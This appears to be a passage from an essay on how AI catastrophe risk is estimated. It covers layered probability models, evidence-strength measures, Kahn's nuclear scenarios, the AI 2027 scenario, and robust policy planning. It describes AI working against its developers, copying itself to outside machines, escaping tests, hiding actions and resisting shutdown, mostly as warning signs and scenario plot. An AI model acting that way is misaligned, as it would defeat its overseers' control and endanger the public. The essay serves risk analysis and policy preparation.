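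| Believer in alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each of the four routes is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. Even a modest change in each route's chance of failure has a large effect on the risk. Lowering that chance from 50 percent to 40 percent reduces the risk to 2.6 percent, while raising it to 60 percent increases the risk to 13 percent.

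Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent, since anyone who wants a lower figure has to be very confident about something. Someone who sees an 80 percent chance that one of the two plateaus saves humanity, for example, still needs at least a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight works in the remaining cases to get the risk down to 5 percent. The argument is a useful challenge to people who dismiss the risk without saying why, but it is weaker as an estimate because the inputs are still opinions.

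### Linked layers and missing ones

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but doubts that people will put the right numbers into it. Much of the oversight of powerful AI would probably rely on other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose that half of oversight's 50 percent chance of success comes from such methods. In the branch where alignment has already failed, those methods are gone, so oversight works only 25 percent of the time. The risk becomes

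0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4 percent

This is higher than 6.25 percent by half (Grossi mistakenly says by a third). If a third kind of oversight is a ban on dangerous research, it is also unavailable once the ban has failed. Splitting oversight equally among the three kinds reduces its chance of working to one in six and raises the risk to 10.4 percent.

The estimated risk can fall just as easily. Adding a fifth layer for survival routes that nobody has thought of, with a 50 percent chance of success, lowers it to 3.1 percent. If that layer contains four separate routes, each with a 50 percent chance, the risk falls to 0.39 percent. Someone who knows nothing, and so writes 50 percent everywhere, can arrive at anything from 0.39 to 10.4 percent depending on how they divide up the possibilities.

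Dung, in another reply, argues that the method gives an upper bound on the risk of catastrophe because it can miss ways to survive, such as a world where many misaligned AI systems keep one another in check. The more traditional method of listing ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound, because it can miss some of those. Dung argues that an analyst should use both, and that if the lower bound exceeds the upper one, at least one of them is wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree in principle and are happy to add a fifth survival story, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their list to the reasons a friend might skip a party. However, a host can list those reasons fairly completely from past experience, and there is no comparable experience of AI catastrophe. The result is also an upper bound only if the other inputs are right, which Grossi questions.

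Economists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, and one has a star while two are blank. At least one side has a star, so the strength of the evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. If asked for a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you saw had a star.

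An estimate of 25 percent for an AI catastrophe could come from someone with strong evidence that the chance is one in four, or from someone with hardly any evidence either way. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for the outcome and against it. That would be an easy improvement, and it would probably show that most estimates in this debate are based on very little evidence. Axios quotes Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, describing such estimation as "just making a wild guess".

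Better mathematics can deal with part of the problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that most AI risk models treat their steps as independent without good reason. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead uses networks in which one event can change the probability of several others. This would handle Grossi's linked layers, but not routes to catastrophe that nobody has identified. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts have to identify the possibilities before they can quantify them.

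### Herman Kahn's stories

Scenarios are the usual tool for that, and they came out of nuclear planning. In the 1950s the physicist Herman Kahn worked at RAND, which advised the US Air Force on a war that nobody had ever fought. Kahn and his colleagues began writing out imaginary crises step by step, and took the word "scenario" from the film business. They wanted to find the points where somebody would have to make a decision, and to make planners deal with details they could skip in an abstract discussion, such as what the president would know after the first explosion and which forces would still be able to take orders.

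Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) includes a table of possible outcomes, ranging from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and 100 years of recovery. Many readers found this monstrous, and some feared it made war easier to start. Kahn thought leaders who refused to think about a nuclear war would handle a crisis worse.

Kahn could base his scenarios on weapons that existed, effects that physicists had measured, and a known enemy. Even so, his recovery times were mostly guesswork, and his detailed scenarios left out the smoke from burning cities, which would kill the most people.

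### AI 2027

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. OpenBrain's AI takes over more and more of the company's research, China steals one of the models, and by autumn 2027 researchers find signs that the newest system is working against them. The story then has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

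The team said it was aiming for predictive accuracy and wanted critics to write rival scenarios. Like Kahn, it used war games, about 25 of them. It had some reason for confidence, since Kokotajlo had anticipated American export controls on AI chips in a 2021 scenario.

Critics attacked both the forecast and the plot. The blogger titotal, a physicist, examined the model behind the dates and found that one of its curves reached superhuman programming within a few years almost regardless of how capable today's AI was. The team has since replaced the model. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected that the leading AI in the story becomes vastly more powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. His objection is close to Jedlička's complaint about gradual disempowerment. It is probably more serious than titotal's, because it would apply even if the dates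 were right.

The early predictions have done fairly well. The team graded its forecasts for 2025 and found that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. On a test of fixing real software bugs, for example, the team had expected a score of 85 percent by the middle of 2025, and the best models reached about 75 percent. AI's hacking ability has advanced faster than predicted. The scenario predicted that AI would be nearly as good as the best human hackers in early 2027, and OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyberattacks in September 2026. But these were the easy predictions, only a few steps ahead of what people could already see, so their accuracy is little help in judging whether an AI would turn on its makers.

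The team was much less certain about timing than the title suggests, and probably less certain than most readers of the story realized. According to a comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, in January 2026 Kokotajlo's 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence was 2027 to 2195, and that of Eli Lifland, a co-author, was 2028 to 2165.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole scenario is about 11 percent. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that professional forecasters can mistake a more detailed scenario for a more likely one. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the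 Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the events that could lead to a suspension.

A single vivid scenario probably helps people who use it to rehearse but harms those who treat it as a forecast. Officials who play through *AI 2027* may discover that nobody in their government has the authority to halt a training run, which would be worth knowing in many other futures. But if they then write rules only for an American company with a misaligned research AI, they will repeat the reactor regulators' mistake of preparing for one large pipe break. The scenario's two endings don't prevent this, since both follow the same path until late 2027.

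### Planning for several futures

The oil company Shell adapted Kahn's method to plan for several futures at once. In the early 1970s its planners wrote scenarios, including one in which the price of oil rose sharply, and asked managers what they would do in each. When the price did rise in 1973, the company had already considered how to respond.

Writing scenarios for AI is harder because so many factors could vary. Kilian and colleagues listed 14, such as who builds the most advanced AI and how suddenly it improves, with three or four settings for most of them. These combine into more than 15 million scenarios. The researchers surveyed experts and used a computer to find four clusters that fitted the answers. Four clusters are manageable, but they are only as reliable as the expert opinions used to produce them.

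The planner then looks for a policy that does tolerably well in every scenario, even if it isn't the best in any. **The figures below are invented.** They show the harm under each policy on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Pandemic made with AI | AI takeover | A few people seize power with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only vetted users get the best models | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Everyone gets them | 80 | 60 | 30 |
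| Vetted users, plus outside audits and access for courts and journalists | 40 | 55 | 45 |

Someone sure of a pandemic or a takeover would choose the first policy, and someone sure of a seizure of power would choose the second. The third is never the best, but it is at most 15 points worse than the best, while each of the others can be 50 points worse.

The method also reduces how much the planner has to know. If the pandemic and the takeover are equally likely, the third policy does the least harm on average whenever the chance of a seizure of power is between about 18 and 60 percent. Experts who can't agree on a figure might well agree that it lies in that range. The weak point is the table, because somebody has to estimate the harms in it and it leaves out any scenario that nobody listed.

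### Signs that would serve several scenarios

A government can also put off some decisions until it knows more, if it knows what signs to look for. Signs that matter in several scenarios are the most useful, because nobody has to work out first which scenario is coming. Axios lists abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before it could escape control, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. Most of these abilities would also make AI more useful to a criminal or a dictator.

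| Warning sign | Why it matters in more than one scenario |
|---|---|
| A model can copy itself to outside machines and keep running there. | It could escape its developer, and criminals could run copies that nobody can withdraw. |
| A model can break into well-protected systems without help. | It could attack infrastructure, steal other models or get out of a test. |
| AI does most of a company's AI research. | People may lose track of the work, one company may pull far ahead, and every other danger may arrive sooner. |
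| The most capable models stay secret for long periods. | Outsiders can't check for misalignment, and a few people have tools that nobody else has. |
| Developers find serious incidents only months afterwards. | Their monitoring would probably miss other kinds of trouble too. |

Slow harms need signs of another kind, such as the social measures that Kulveit and colleagues would track.

People will also interpret the same sign differently. In an example the Forecasting Research Institute uses to show how informative its better questions were, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent would raise that to about 3.4 percent if the warning sign appeared and lower it to 0.4 percent if it didn't. Even after more than tripling, the sceptic's estimate would be far below that of someone who started at 25 percent. The sceptics in the study said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would sway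 them more than theory. The break-ins of 2026 were demonstrations of a sort, although the models were carrying out tasks that people had given them.

A warning also does little good if nobody acts on it. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same safeguard and destroys humanity. They conclude that safety work can have a hidden downside, since an accident might have led to a ban. They don't suggest causing an accident, but they want people to prepare to use any that happens.

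Grossi is less sure that such a reaction would help. After Chernobyl and other accidents, funding for nuclear research largely disappeared, and countries kept running older reactors when they might have built safer ones. Similarly, if a ban on AI research later collapsed, people could have only outdated methods for controlling the AI systems built afterward.

Publishing near misses would avoid some of this, because people could learn from an accident that a safeguard had prevented. It would work best if governments and companies agreed beforehand what each warning sign should trigger, such as an outside investigation or a delay to the next training run. Otherwise they would have to decide during a crisis, when the developer has the most to lose from stopping.
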